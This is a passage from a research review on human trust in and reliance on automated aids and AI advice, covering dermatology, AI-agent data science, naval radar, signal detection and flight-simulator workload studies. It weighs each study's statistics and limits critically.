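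More experienced dermatologists trusted the AI less and relied on it less, and lower trust accounted for part of the lower reliance. This part was small. Through trust, each additional ten years of experience was associated with a decrease of about 0.01 in the weight of advice, which averaged only about 0.1. Because the dermatologists rated their trust after the task, those who had ignored the advice may also have given lower trust ratings as a result. More experienced dermatologists were more confident in their first judgements but not more accurate. Neither enthusiasm for technology nor a sense of mastery over it predicted trust or reliance, so these effects probably do not come from being comfortable with technology in general.

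Studies of other clinicians also suggest that less expert people follow advice more. *Do as AI say* reports that physicians with less expertise in the task agreed with advice more often, whether it supposedly came from an AI or a person. However, physicians at every level often accepted wrong advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, qualified radiographers trusted AI less than students did. Wrong AI feedback lowered the radiographers' accuracy by 4.3% and the students' by 9.6%. The radiographers were probably older, so generation and expertise are hard to separate in this study.

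### Professionals working with an AI agent

AI agents that carry out whole tasks let novices delegate work they could not do themselves. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at one large technology company. Each had 30 minutes to use the same AI agent to build a model predicting which employees were likely to leave a firm. The task came from a real hiring test for data scientists, and the data did not record who had left. Given a single prompt, the agent would invent a label for leavers from certain variables and then predict that label from the same variables. The resulting model was over 90% accurate at predicting this label but gave no information about who would leave.

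The researchers classed eight participants as experts in data science and twelve as novices. Before the task, participants answered four questions about how much they trusted AI with data science and how comfortable they were delegating to it. Trust rose with expertise, with a correlation of 0.51. But the expertise score combined years of experience, unaided practice, self-confidence and how often people used AI for such work, so some of the correlation may reflect familiarity with AI.

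People who were more comfortable delegating were also more confident in the output at the end, with a rank correlation of 0.68. Graders did not rate their work as better, since answers to the four questions did not predict how complete or valid the graders judged the work.

Trust also predicted little about how participants worked in the study by Ma and colleagues. One data scientist said that people like him now read only summaries in their daily work, yet he worked closely through this unfamiliar dataset. A designer with the lowest trust score handed the work over to the agent anyway. "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it," she said. "But I need to." She deferred because she knew too little to do otherwise, much as the argument about novices supposes. Other novices seem to have been less aware of how much they would hand over. On a five-step scale of human involvement, novices had on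 average described themselves as about one step more involved than observers then found them to be, while experts' descriptions nearly matched what observers found. These descriptions were of participants' usual work, though, which may explain some of the difference.

Participants who stayed more involved understood their results better but completed less of the task. Experts scored 51% on questions about what they had built, compared with 22% for novices, but three of the eight experts scored zero. One of those three had passed the job to several agents and ran out of time before reviewing the result. Eleven of the participants' 15 models contained the circular label, and none of the people who built those 11 noticed, including four experts. The only two participants who spotted or avoided it were experienced data scientists.

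With 20 people, these correlations are very imprecise. By a standard approximation, the true value for the 0.68 correlation could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. The graders could assess validity in only 17 cases, so even a correlation of 0.4 between trust and validity could not have been distinguished from chance. The study therefore gives no evidence that more trusting participants did better work, but it can't rule out a moderate link in either direction. All the participants worked for one company, did one timed task and assessed their own expertise. Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test.

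### Experts who reject good advice

Relying less on automation helps only if people reject the advice that is wrong. In the dermatology experiment by Küper and colleagues, the doctor's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right in 1,384 of 5,352 judgements. The doctors switched to the right answer in 139 of these cases, or 10%. In another 569 cases the doctor was right and the AI wrong, and the doctors kept their answer 86% of the time. Overall, the AI raised their accuracy by about one percentage point, whereas adopting its answer every time would have raised it by about 15. The scoring somewhat exaggerates the doctors' errors because it counted answers near the middle of the scale as wrong, but they still lost far more accuracy by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice.

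More experience was associated with lower trust in the AI and, through that lower trust, with fewer switches to both wrong and right answers. Dermatologists with more than five years' experience did not gain detectably more accuracy from the AI than those with less. Their experience seems to have made them warier of all advice rather than better at telling good advice from bad.

In some settings, experts also think less of advice because it came from a machine. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* found that non-specialist physicians rated advice about the same whether it was labelled as an AI's or a radiologist's. In an earlier study with the same materials, specialists in the task had rated advice lower when it was labelled as an AI's. But the specialists had seen some wrong advice and the other physicians had not, which could also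 explain the specialists' lower ratings.

*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a condition of the gullet, found that when the AI was right, non-experts were more likely than experts to correct a wrong first diagnosis, and experts were more likely to abandon a right one. The difference was only just statistically significant, and distrust of the AI alone would not obviously lead experts to abandon a diagnosis that it supported.

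Expertise can also improve how people use advice. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, doctors and medical students diagnosed ear infections with an AI that was 86% accurate. The most experienced doctors were the most accurate with its help. Students, followed by the least experienced doctors, were most prone to follow it when it was wrong and to ignore it when it was right. Simple deference would produce only the first error. Novices who make both are bad at telling good advice from bad, and knowledge of the subject helps with this. Similarly, Sutton and colleagues describe a study of bankruptcy specialists in which a system made novices' judgements more biased, while experts used its advice to moderate biases they already had.

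These results may differ from the dermatologists' because the more experienced ear doctors were more accurate, whereas the more experienced dermatologists were not. Experts also need a way to see why the machine disagrees with them, and they have to use it. The dermatologists saw only a rating. Jensen and colleagues gave their participants access to a decision aid's reasoning, but according to Sutton and colleagues, Jensen's team found no sign that the experts looked at it.

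## Difficulty of the task the automation helps with

Difficulty here means a property of the task the automation helps with that makes a person working alone less likely to get it right, or makes the work more laborious. For example, our waterworks operator would find it harder to work out which of fifty pumps is running unevenly than which of five. The larger number makes the task harder for experts and beginners alike, though an expert may still find it easier than a beginner does. If the phone rings while the operator is studying the pumps, she has more to do, but the judgement itself is no harder.

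Experimenters set objective difficulty, for example by adding pumps, and can check it by measuring how often people succeed without help. Perceived difficulty is how hard people think the task is, and researchers usually ask them to rate it. The two can differ, and an operator deciding whether she needs help can consider only the difficulty she perceives.

Whatever makes a task harder for people often makes it harder for the machine too. If an alarm makes more errors with fifty pumps than with five, its reliability has changed, so any effect on the operator is not due to the situation alone. To isolate the effect of difficulty, an experimenter has to hold the machine's accuracy constant, which several of the studies below did not do.

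### Always-on aids and optional automation

Patton cites four studies of always-on aids, published between 2004 and 2011, in which people relied more on the aid as their work became harder. But in early experiments with optional automation, which people can switch on or off, Lee and Moray found that difficulty did not affect the decision to use it, and Riley found the same. Harris and colleagues also found no effect in 1995, but they had only ten participants and could easily have missed one.

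An operator with an always-on aid already has its advice when she reaches a hard case. With optional automation, she has to recognize that the case is hard, conclude that the machine would do better than she would, and make the effort to switch it on. If she fails at any of these steps, the difficulty of the case will not affect her choice.

### One hostile ship among many

Patton tested optional automation with a task based on naval radar. Participants moved their own ship around a screen one step at a time, and all the other ships moved when they did. One of the other ships was hostile and either hunted the participant's ship by closing in on it or shadowed it by copying its movements. After 6 to 35 moves, participants had to say which ship was hostile and what it was doing. The aid, a pair of machine-learning models, outlined suspicious ships in yellow, or in red when the models' confidence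 was higher.

In the first experiment, 50 people recruited online faced 5, 10, 15 or 20 other ships. They did 16 trials alone and 16 with the aid, then 8 in which the aid was off unless they switched it on. More ships made the task much harder. Without the aid, people were right 36% of the time with 5 ships and 16% with 20.

Use of the aid rose with the number of ships, from 52% to 55%, 59% and 63%, but the differences across the four levels were not statistically significant. Patton then compared only the lowest and highest levels and found a significant difference (p = 0.03). This is weak evidence, because it comes from one of six possible pairwise comparisons and the overall test was not significant.

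The aid also became less accurate as ships were added. By the end of a trial, it was highlighting the hostile ship 89% of the time with 5 ships but only 62% with 20. People therefore used it slightly more often when it was less accurate. This was reasonable, because the aid raised their accuracy by about the same amount in both cases, 18 percentage points with 5 ships and 19 with 20.

However, participants who did badly without the aid were no more likely to use it than those who did well (correlation 0.007), although the screen showed after every trial whether they had been right. Some who were right less than a fifth of the time without the aid still left it off. Patton suggests that they could not tell how much it was helping, since the feedback did not show whether they or the aid had caused a wrong answer.

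### The second ship experiment

In the second experiment, Patton had participants rate their trust and self-confidence from 1 to 5 after every block in which they could choose whether to use the aid, not only at the end. Patton also widened the range of difficulty to 2, 15 and 28 ships. The analysis covers 86 people in two groups. One group worked with 2 ships and then 15, and the other with 28 and then 15. Each group did the task by hand and with the aid before choosing on each trial whether to use it.

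| | 2 ships | 15 ships | 28 ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, all blocks | 74% | 56% | 49% |
| Rated difficulty without the aid (1–5) | 2.37 | 4.06 | 4.29 |
| Trials on which people chose the aid | 45% | 78% | 83% |

Use of the aid rose sharply between 2 and 15 ships, but the further rise at 28 was small enough to be due to chance. Rated difficulty also rose sharply and then slightly.

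Patton also calculated accuracy after subtracting what people would score by guessing, which is 25% with two ships but only about 3% with 15. The adjusted scores hardly changed (50 points with two ships, 52 with 15 and 48 with 28), and Patton concludes that people's choices depended on how hard the task seemed, not how hard it was. But subtraction understates relative performance on the two-ship task, because nobody can score more than 75 points above chance on it. People achieved about two-thirds of the highest possible score above chance with two ships, just over half with 15 and just under half with 28. By this measure the task did get harder as ships were added, so perceived and objective difficulty rose together.

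The ratings show which side of the comparison between person and machine changed. The best evidence comes from the group that went from 2 ships to 15, because it compares the same people at both levels. Their average trust was 3.20 with 2 ships and 3.21 with 15, while their self-confidence fell from 3.31 to 2.43. The change in the trust–self-confidence gap is the change in trust minus the change in self-confidence:

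0.01 − (−0.88) = 0.89

When there were more ships to watch, the gap went from −0.11 to 0.78, almost entirely because participants were much less confident of doing well without the aid. Their opinion of the aid itself did not improve. This is what the comparison route predicts.

Everyone in this group did the 15-ship block after the 2-ship block, so they might have used the aid more because they were tired or had got used to it. That is unlikely to be the main reason, because the other group used the aid on 83% of trials in their first block of choices, which had 28 ships.

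### How much the ratings explain

Patton used a logistic regression to estimate how each rating changes the odds of using the aid (the chance of use divided by the chance of non-use) while the others stay the same. The coefficient was −0.53 for self-confidence and 0.39 for trust. One more point of self-confidence therefore multiplied the odds of use by about 0.59 (e^−0.53), and one more point of trust multiplied them by about 1.48 (e^0.39). For someone who would otherwise use the aid half the time, an extra point of self-confidence lowers the chance of use to 37%, and an extra point of trust raises it to 60%.

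The curve that relates trust and self-confidence to use of the automation has a separately estimated weight for each. Self-confidence has the larger weight, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the difference is real. By the usual approximation, the true multiplier could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.77 for self-confidence and from 1.04 to 2.1 for trust.

The coefficients imply that a fall of 0.88 points in self-confidence multiplies the odds of using the aid by about 1.6, which would raise use from 45% to 57%. This group used the aid on at least 70% of trials with 15 ships, so something besides rated self-confidence must have changed their behaviour.

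When Patton added the number of ships to the regression, each extra ship raised the odds of using the automation by about 6%, even among people with the same self-confidence, and trust no longer reliably predicted use. Thirteen extra ships would multiply the odds by about 2.2, and the fall in self-confidence would multiply them by about 1.5. Together, these changes would raise use from 45% to 73%, close to the group's actual rate. This rough calculation uses rounded coefficients from the same data, so it describes the result but does not test it.

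The part that self-confidence leaves unexplained could be due to effort. Watching 15 ships by eye is far more work than watching two, and someone might switch on the aid to save effort even if she thought she could manage alone. It could also be due to poor measurement. A single question with five possible answers measures self-confidence only crudely, and the number of ships may reflect changes in self-confidence that the question missed. Neither rated workload nor rated difficulty predicted use once the regression included trust and self-confidence, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because people use rating scales differently and one participant's 4 may be another's 3.

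Trust rose slightly at the highest level of difficulty. In the group that worked with both 15 and 28 ships, it averaged 3.34 with 15 and 3.49 with 28, a statistically significant difference. The aid performed no better with 28 ships, and may have performed worse, as it did in the first experiment. Participants may have judged it partly against their own struggles, or they may have been less able to spot its errors among so many ships. Their self-confidence averaged 2.31 with 15 ships and 2.17 with 28, but that difference was not statistically significant. Trust can therefore change with difficulty even when the aid has not improved, though the change here was only 0.15 points on a five-point scale.

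### An attempt to change perceived difficulty alone

Patton designed the second experiment mainly to separate perceived from objective difficulty. Both groups faced the same task with 15 ships, but Patton expected it to seem harder to the group that had just dealt with two ships than to the group that had just dealt with 28. This is an anchoring effect, in which people judge a later experience against an earlier one. If perceived difficulty drives the use of automation, the group that started with two ships should have used the aid more.

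The attempt to change how difficult the task seemed failed. People who had started with two ships rated the difficulty of 15 ships at 3.97, and those who had started with 28 rated it at 4.15. The difference was small enough to be due to chance and was in the opposite direction from the one intended, as a pilot study with 30 people had suggested it might be. Use of the aid did not differ reliably between the groups either. Because both groups found the task about equally hard, the experiment can't show whether perceived difficulty would have changed their choices.

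Schwark and colleagues used a simpler method in a 2010 study with an always-on aid, according to Patton. They told participants that certain trials would be difficult, whether or not they were, and participants then agreed with the aid more often. The team did not ask participants how hard they found the trials, so the warning may have worked in some other way, for example by implying that the experimenters expected people to need the aid.

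### Results that point the other way

Patton cites two studies as evidence that people may depend less on automation when a task is harder. In one of them, Monroe and Vangsness (2022), *The Effects of Task Difficulty and Stress on Trust*, people navigated mazes under time pressure with a GPS-like aid. Maze difficulty and stress both affected what the study calls trust, but Patton also lists it among the studies that infer trust from behaviour. People who follow fewer directions in a hard maze may trust the aid less, or they may trust it as much as before but be trying to save time. The aid's reliability also varied, so the study is poor evidence about attitudes, whichever way behaviour changed.

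The other, a 2022 preprint by Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues, concludes that people use aids less efficiently as detection gets harder. Efficiency compares how well people do with an aid to how well they could do if they made the best use of it. It differs from reliance because people can rely on an aid as much as before, or more, and still become less efficient if they should have increased their reliance further.

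The mathematics of signal detection shows how this happens. Suppose our operator judges from a vibration reading whether a pump is failing. Failing pumps give higher readings on average, but the two groups overlap, so she needs a cutoff above which she will call a pump faulty. When the alarm sounds, she should lower the cutoff and accept weaker evidence of a fault. When it is silent, she should raise it by the same amount. If half of the pumps she examines are failing and the alarm is equally accurate for both kinds, the best size for this shift is

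ln(r / (1 − r)) / d′

where r is the alarm's reliability and d′ is the distance between the average readings of healthy and failing pumps, measured in units of their spread. A smaller d′ means a harder task. Halving d′ doubles the shift she should make. The figures below are for an alarm that is right 90% of the time, and they compare the best shift with a fixed shift of 1.

| | Easier task (d′ = 2) | Harder task (d′ = 1) |
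|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the alarm | 84% | 69% |
| Best shift | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Accuracy with the best shift | 93% | 90% |
| Accuracy with a shift of 1 | 93% | 87% |
| Agreement with the alarm, best shift | 94% | 99% |
| Agreement with the alarm, shift of 1 | 93% | 91% |

An operator who always shifts her cutoff by 1 does almost as well as she could on the easier task, but on the harder one she does worse than if she had obeyed the alarm. She may trust the alarm as much as before but fail to allow for how unreliable her own reading is there.

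*Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection* (Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people behave like this. Participants judged from numerical readings whether a signal was present, and the readings for signal and noise were further apart for some groups than for others. Earlier research had suggested that people shift their cutoff in the right direction but not far enough. The data fitted better with a mixed account in which people sometimes shift their cutoff and sometimes accept the aid's answer without weighing it.

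*Leaving money on the table* (2025) varied task difficulty and the aid's reliability separately among 127 people, so the aid did not get worse as the task got harder. People always did worse than they could have with the aid, and they fell furthest short when the task was hardest and when the aid was most reliable. The study's explanation is that people did not increase their reliance on the aid enough. This is compatible with the older finding that people rely more on always-on aids when tasks are hard, since they may rely more but still not enough.

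Other things besides the option to ignore or switch off an aid can keep people from using it well. Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, gave 126 people a similar ship task with six other ships and an aid that the experimenters turned on for them. People often followed the aid and became faster and more accurate, but they still did less well than the aid made possible.

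### Whether people notice the difficulty

Studies may disagree partly because difficulty is more visible in some tasks than in others. Anyone can see that 15 ships are more than two. Patton cites research by Vangsness and Young suggesting that people judge difficulty largely from such cues, which are available at the start and don't depend on skill. The difference between 15 and 28 ships is just as visible, but both screens look crowded, and people rated them almost equally hard.

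People more easily miss difficulty that shows up only in their results. Patton's warehouse students, for example, performed worse without losing self-confidence. The early experiments with optional automation may have found no effect because people did not notice the difficulty, but this is a guess without ratings of perceived difficulty. *Perceptions of Difficulty in an Automation-Supported Task* (2025) raises the possibility that people switch automation on at the wrong times because they misjudge how hard the task is.

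### Whether the task seems hard for the machine too

An operator who knows that a task is hard for her has reason to delegate it only if she thinks the machine will do it better. *Navigating Task Delegation in Human-Automation Teams* (2025) connects this judgment with a bias in how people compare themselves with others. They tend to rank themselves above average on easy tasks and below average on hard ones, as if the difficulty affected only them. If people compare themselves with machines in the same way, they will delegate too little when a task is easy and more readily when it is hard.

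In *Judgments of difficulty in the presence of automation* (Driggs, 2023), eighty people alternated between doing a visual search task and watching automation do it. After each trial, they said whether it had been easier or harder than the one before. Those who had started by doing the task themselves thought it was easier for the automation, although the task was identical. They also gave less and less weight to the automation's misses when judging how hard its trials were.

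Task difficulty also seems to affect how much people rely on algorithms compared with other people. Bogert (2021), in *Essays on the Human Propensity to Rely on Algorithms*, gave participants identical advice and told them that it came from either an algorithm or a crowd. On a task with a correct answer, people gave the algorithm's advice more weight relative to the crowd's as the task became harder. Because the advice was identical, its quality cannot explain the difference. Comparing two sources of outside advice also avoids a problem with the many studies that compare the weight people give to an algorithm with the weight they give to their own judgement, where overconfidence can look like distrust of the algorithm. Participants may have assumed that a task that was hard for them would also be hard for a crowd but not for an algorithm. However, the weight they gave to advice measures reliance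 and does not directly show what they believed.

Harder tasks may reduce reliance on an aid when people can see that the aid also does worse on them. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) describes two opposing effects of difficulty. People need more help with a hard problem, but the aid also makes more errors on it, which can reduce their trust. In a simulation, participants steered a ship to avoid colliding with another, and an aid advised them whether to turn left or right. A problem was harder when the ships were on course to pass very close to each other, because it was difficult to tell which turn was safer. Participants followed the advice less on harder problems, although Pharmer and colleagues had expected them to follow it more. Their analysis attributed this to the aid's lower reliability on those problems and the resulting loss of trust. Under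 the definition used here, this is an effect of the machine rather than the situation.

How much an error reduces trust also depends on whether people notice it. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites earlier findings that mistakes on easy tasks reduce trust more, because people can see that the answer is wrong. An operator who can't tell which of fifty pumps is failing may never discover that the alarm picked the wrong one. But on the collision task, participants saw a score after each manoeuvre, so bad advice could become obvious even when the problem had been hard.

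An experimenter could test these explanations by asking people to rate how hard each case is for them and for the machine, and by holding the machine's accuracy constant across levels of difficulty. The experimenter would also need to consider the order of practice. In Driggs's experiment, people who watched the automation first later rated the task as easier than the others did, even when they were doing it themselves, which might make them less inclined to ask for help. Patton's warehouse students chose the aid less often if they had started with it, but a false impression of ease probably does not explain their choice, because they rated their workload almost the same whichever way they had started (3.45 and 3.43 out of 5).

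## Workload from competing tasks

Answering the phone leaves our waterworks operator with less attention for the pumps. It is a concurrent task, meaning one that a person does at the same time as the task the automation assists. Experimenters can use concurrent tasks to make people busier without changing the automation or the task it assists, so any change in trust must come from the situation.

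### Task load and workload

Task load is the demand a task imposes, such as the number of calls in an hour, and the experimenter sets it. Workload is the share of a person's mental resources that this demand takes up, so it also depends on the person. Twenty calls an hour might occupy a third of an experienced operator's attention and nearly all of a beginner's. Sato (2020), in *Exploring the Effects of Task Priority on Attention Allocation and Trust*, uses Hart and Staveland's definition of workload as the burden that performing at a certain level places on a person.

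Hart and Staveland also devised the NASA Task Load Index, the questionnaire that most of the experiments below use. Despite its name, it measures workload. After a task, people rate how mentally and physically demanding it was, how rushed they felt, how hard they worked, how frustrated they were and how well they did. Each rating has 21 steps, and the six add up to a score between 6 and 126.

These ratings don't always match how well people perform. Suppose the operator's work takes up 60% of her capacity on one day and 90% on the next. She finishes it on both days, so she gets the same results with more effort on the second. On the third day, the work would take up 120% of her capacity. If she tries to do it all, she will make mistakes and feel overwhelmed. If she leaves half the calls unanswered, she may feel no busier than the day before, although she is getting less done. Something similar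 may have happened in Patton's warehouse experiment, where students made more mistakes with the harder package codes but felt hardly any busier.

The six ratings are not always closely related either. Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn (2016), in *In Automation We Trust?*, gave the index to 126 students who had just used a computer to choose a route for a military convoy. The answers scored only 0.49 on a standard measure of consistency, compared with 0.87 for the trust questionnaire. Pearson and colleagues suspect that the question about physical demand lowered the score, since it hardly applies to work done with a mouse.

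### Leaning on the aid or losing sight of it

One prediction is that a busy operator will rely on her alarm more because she has no time to check it or do its task herself. As in the cost route, she is saving effort, so her opinion of the alarm need not change. The opposite prediction, which follows the exposure route, is that she will look at the alarm and the gauges less, misjudge how well the alarm works and come to trust it less.

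The first prediction is about reliance and the second is about trust. An operator could follow an alarm more often while trusting it less, so the predictions conflict less than they seem to.

The second prediction is also incomplete, because looking less should make her opinion of the alarm less accurate but could make it either too high or too low. She may think too highly of the alarm if she stops checking altogether. If she looks at the gauges too briefly to find the fault, she may mistake a correct alarm for a false one and think too little of it.

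### A warning light in a flight simulator

Much of the evidence on trust comes from Yusuke Yamani's research group at Old Dominion University in Virginia, which has run variations of one experiment since 2018. Students use the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a simplified flight simulator that NASA developed. They use a joystick to keep a drifting circle inside a dotted square. They also watch four engine gauges with the help of a warning light. When the light turns red, they reset it and, if a gauge really has gone out of range, press the button for that gauge.

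The light is correct 70% of the time, and in the later experiments all its errors are false alarms. The experimenters increase the task load by doubling the frequency of the force that pushes the circle off course, from about one cycle every 17 seconds to one every 8. The gauges and the light work as before.

In the first experiment (Karpinsky and colleagues, 2018), people under the heavier load looked at the gauges less and trusted the light less. The trust questionnaire covered three aspects of automation that Lee and See distinguish: what it does (performance), how it does it (process) and why its designers made it (purpose). Scores for performance and process fell, but scores for purpose did not. *Automation trust increases under high-workload multitasking scenarios involving risk* (Sato, Yamani and colleagues, 2019) reports the 2018 team's reasoning that people new to the simulator had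 to judge the light by watching it, and that busy people saw too little of it to judge correctly.

Sato and colleagues wondered whether the students had neglected the gauges because little depended on the result. They repeated the experiment with 40 people and told one group that anyone who performed badly would have to redo it, though they never enforced this. Everyone worked for 20 minutes under each load and answered the trust questions halfway through.

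Workload had no overall effect on trust, but its effect differed depending on whether people expected a penalty. On the performance questions, which give a score from 5 to 60, average trust under the heavier load fell from 46.31 to 42.84 among people who faced no penalty and rose from 45.21 to 48.47 among those who expected one.

Sato and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which express how many times more likely the data are if an effect exists than if it does not. The factor for the difference between the groups was 4.6, which is moderate evidence that load affected them differently. The factor for the rise in the penalty group was 1.9, which is very weak evidence of a rise. For the fall in the other group it was 0.75, which is slight evidence that there was no fall.

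The paper's title overstates its results, because the participants hardly felt busier under the heavier load. Their average workload score was 49.8 under the lighter load and 51.7 under the heavier one, and the data were 3.3 times more likely if there was no real difference than if there was one. The time they spent looking at the gauges did not clearly change either. The main sign of an effect was that participants were slightly more likely to look back from the gauges to the circle under the heavier load. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about workload, regardless of how trust changed.

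### Priorities and interruptions

Sato, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust*, produced a much larger difference in workload. They added a third task, keeping two fuel tanks supplied, and asked about trust only after each 20-minute block, so the questions no longer gave people a rest halfway through. Among the 34 people in the analysis, the average workload score rose from 66 under the lighter load to 77 under the heavier one. Under the heavier load, they spent 46% of their time looking at the circle, up from 32%, and 11% looking at the gauges, down from 13%.

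Sato and colleagues suspected that busy people trust the light less because they put the tracking task first. They set each person a tracking target based on their practice results. One group could let the circle wander further from the centre than it had in practice, and the other had to keep it closer. They expected load to reduce trust mainly in the group with the stricter target, but the opposite happened. The table gives the average scores on the performance questions for this experiment and the one with the penalty.

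| Group | Lighter load | Heavier load | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty for doing badly | 46.31 | 42.84 | −3.47 |
| Threat of a repeat | 45.21 | 48.47 | +3.26 |
| Relaxed tracking target | 45.53 | 40.41 | −5.12 |
| Strict tracking target | 42.82 | 42.82 | 0 |

Trust scores in the relaxed group fell by about one point per question on a 12-point scale, and the evidence for this is strong (a Bayes factor of 16.6). The 2022 paper misreports the earlier experiment as showing that load lowered trust only when people perceived a high risk, when the scores actually fell in the group with the lower risk.

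Sato and colleagues suggest that the strict target kept people's attention on the circle at both levels of load, which left little for the light. The strict group did look at the gauges only 10% of the time, compared with 14% in the relaxed group. But the strict group did not trust the light reliably less than the relaxed group, which is a problem for the idea that people trust the light less because they see less of it. There was also no clear evidence that the heavier load reduced looking by different amounts in the two groups, although it reduced trust in only one.

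The participants' mistakes give a rough idea of how badly they could have misjudged the warning light. They responded wrongly to 6% of genuine warnings under the lower workload and 9% under the higher one. If they mistook all of those warnings for false alarms, a light that was right 70% of the time would have seemed right about 66% of the time under the lower workload (0.70 × 0.94) and 64% under the higher one (0.70 × 0.91). This difference of two percentage points seems too small to explain the fall in trust, though people may form impressions that don't show in their button presses.

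The wording of the questions may also have contributed. One statement is that the aid's advice "reliably helps me perform well", and busy people may agree with it less because they perform worse. A second questionnaire, with more direct questions about whether the system was dependable and whether people could trust it, showed no clear effect of load. However, the questions about purpose also mention performing well, and their scores did not clearly change.

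Unlike the tracking task, phone calls are intermittent. Sato, Jackson and Yamani (2024), in *Number of interrupting events influences response time in multitasking*, tested interruptions by replacing the fuel task with radio messages that told people to change a frequency. Heavier tracking load again lowered trust, but the number of messages did not affect it.

In *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation*, Cui, Sato and colleagues (2024) later reanalysed the eye movements of the 40 students in that experiment, who had received either 4 or 16 messages in each 20-minute block. The students' gaze was more concentrated and more predictable under the heavier tracking load, but more spread out and less predictable when messages were more frequent. A task that holds the eyes in one place may therefore affect trust in a way that brief interruptions do not. However, the experiment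 was better at detecting an effect of tracking load than of message rate, because each student worked under both loads but received messages at only one rate.

All these participants were students with little or no experience of the simulator, and three in ten warnings from the light they judged were false. Such false alarms may be especially annoying to someone who is struggling with another task. People might not lose trust in a more reliable aid in the same way.

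### Workload ratings and trust ratings

In the convoy study by Pearson and colleagues, students who reported a higher workload trusted the automation less. A digital map implied one route, and a human intelligence officer recommended a different one in a video. After choosing a route, the students rated their workload, the risk, and their trust in each source. An increase of one standard deviation in workload was associated with a decrease of a quarter of a standard deviation in trust in the map.

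Pearson and colleagues suggest that busy people have fewer resources for assessing whether automation deserves their trust. But they did not manipulate workload, so the result could also be explained by differences in how people reacted to the task or by the effort of resolving the conflict between the map and the officer. For example, someone who distrusted the map may have worked harder to decide.

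Trust could affect workload, as a study of automated driving illustrates. In *Effects of automation trust in drivers’ visual distraction during automation*, drivers in a low-trust group reported more mental load and effort than those in a high-trust group. They also scanned the areas relevant to driving more often, while the high-trust group spent more time watching videos. If distrust leads people to check more, and checking takes effort, workload and trust will be negatively related even if workload has no effect on trust.

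### Accepting advice under pressure

The warning-light experiments cannot properly test whether busy people rely more on an aid. The light does not indicate which gauge has failed, so participants must check the gauges before they can respond fully to a genuine warning, and they cannot save effort by obeying the light.

In *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment* (Daly, 2002), 40 graduate students and cadets connected with the US Air Force directed aircraft in a simulated air battle while a computer recommended where to send them. Directing an aircraft by hand took at least three mouse clicks and some careful positioning. Accepting a recommendation took one click, and participants could also accept all the current recommendations at once from a menu.

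Daly varied both trust and task load. Half the participants read that an enemy had attacked the computer system and that its recommendations might be unreliable. The heavier task load involved about two and a half times as many aircraft on both sides. The extra aircraft added more of the same work, but they competed for attention much as a separate task would. Most participants correctly identified their load as light or heavy. Each of the four groups had ten people, who rated their trust from 1 to 6 after the battle.

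| Briefing | Trust, light load | Trust, heavy load | Advice accepted, light load | Advice accepted, heavy load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack mentioned | 4.72 | 4.90 | 82% | 84% |
| Attack on the system | 3.54 | 3.38 | 42% | 62% |

Among people who had read about the attack, those with the heavier load accepted 20 percentage points more of the system's advice than those with the lighter load, although they trusted the system no more. A simple explanation is that accepting advice takes less effort. Every extra aircraft adds several clicks for people working by hand, while the menu lets them accept any number of recommendations at once.

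Load made almost no difference to people who had not read about an attack, perhaps because they already accepted most of the advice. Daly concluded that load matters more when trust is low, but only compared the groups in pairs, which does not test that claim directly. Based on the group averages and error variance, the effect of load was 18 percentage points larger when trust was low (p ≈ 0.055), just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

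Biros and Gunsch, who sat on Daly's thesis committee, published an article with Daly in 2004 on task load, trust in automation and detecting deception. Pearson and colleagues cite it as evidence that people rely more on automation when their workload is higher. The figures in the thesis suggest a narrower conclusion, because higher load clearly raised reliance only among people who had reason to doubt the system.

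Other experiments found no such effect. In Zhang and Yang's experiment, a heavier task load changed neither reliance nor trust, although *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) cites their work when it gives multitasking as an example of an environmental influence on trust. The students in Patton's warehouse experiment were also no more likely to switch on their aid when the other task became harder.

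Busy people are sometimes worse at catching an aid's mistakes. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people supervised three automated displays that were right 70%, 85% and 95% of the time. They noticed fewer failures when their workload was high. They may have relied on the displays more, or they may have meant to check them and not managed to. They divided their attention about equally among the displays, so they did not save effort by checking the most reliable one less.

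### Army aviators and optional automation

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, measured trust, workload and use of automation in 17 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,200 flight hours. The aviators used the Army's version of the same simulator. In each of four five-minute trials, they tracked a target, monitored gauges, managed fuel and handled radio communications.

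The aviators could switch on automation for any task at any time. The system also prompted them to do so when their performance on a task fell below a set level. Before the trials, they rated how readily they trust automation in general. They rated their workload several times during each trial and their trust in this system after each trial.

Aviators who were more trusting in general also tended to trust this system more. But neither trust rating predicted how often they turned on the automation themselves, whether they followed the prompts or how long they left the automation running. This is some evidence that trust can fail to predict reliance when people are busy, though the sample was too small to rule out a link. General trust was measured only once per person, so the study could easily have missed a true correlation as large as 0.5 in either direction.

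The aviators' choices depended more on which task it was. Across 68 trials, they chose to hand over fuel management 59 times and tracking 51 times, but communications only 25 times and the gauges 24 times. Ranes and colleagues point out that fuel management and tracking need continuous attention or adjustment, so handing them over frees more attention.

Workload predicted whether the aviators followed prompts. Their average workload rating was 20.8 on tasks where they followed a prompt and 15.9 on tasks where they did not. The sample was small, and workload may not have caused the difference. Prompts appeared only when a task was going badly, and an aviator who is losing control of it may both feel busier and have more to gain from help.

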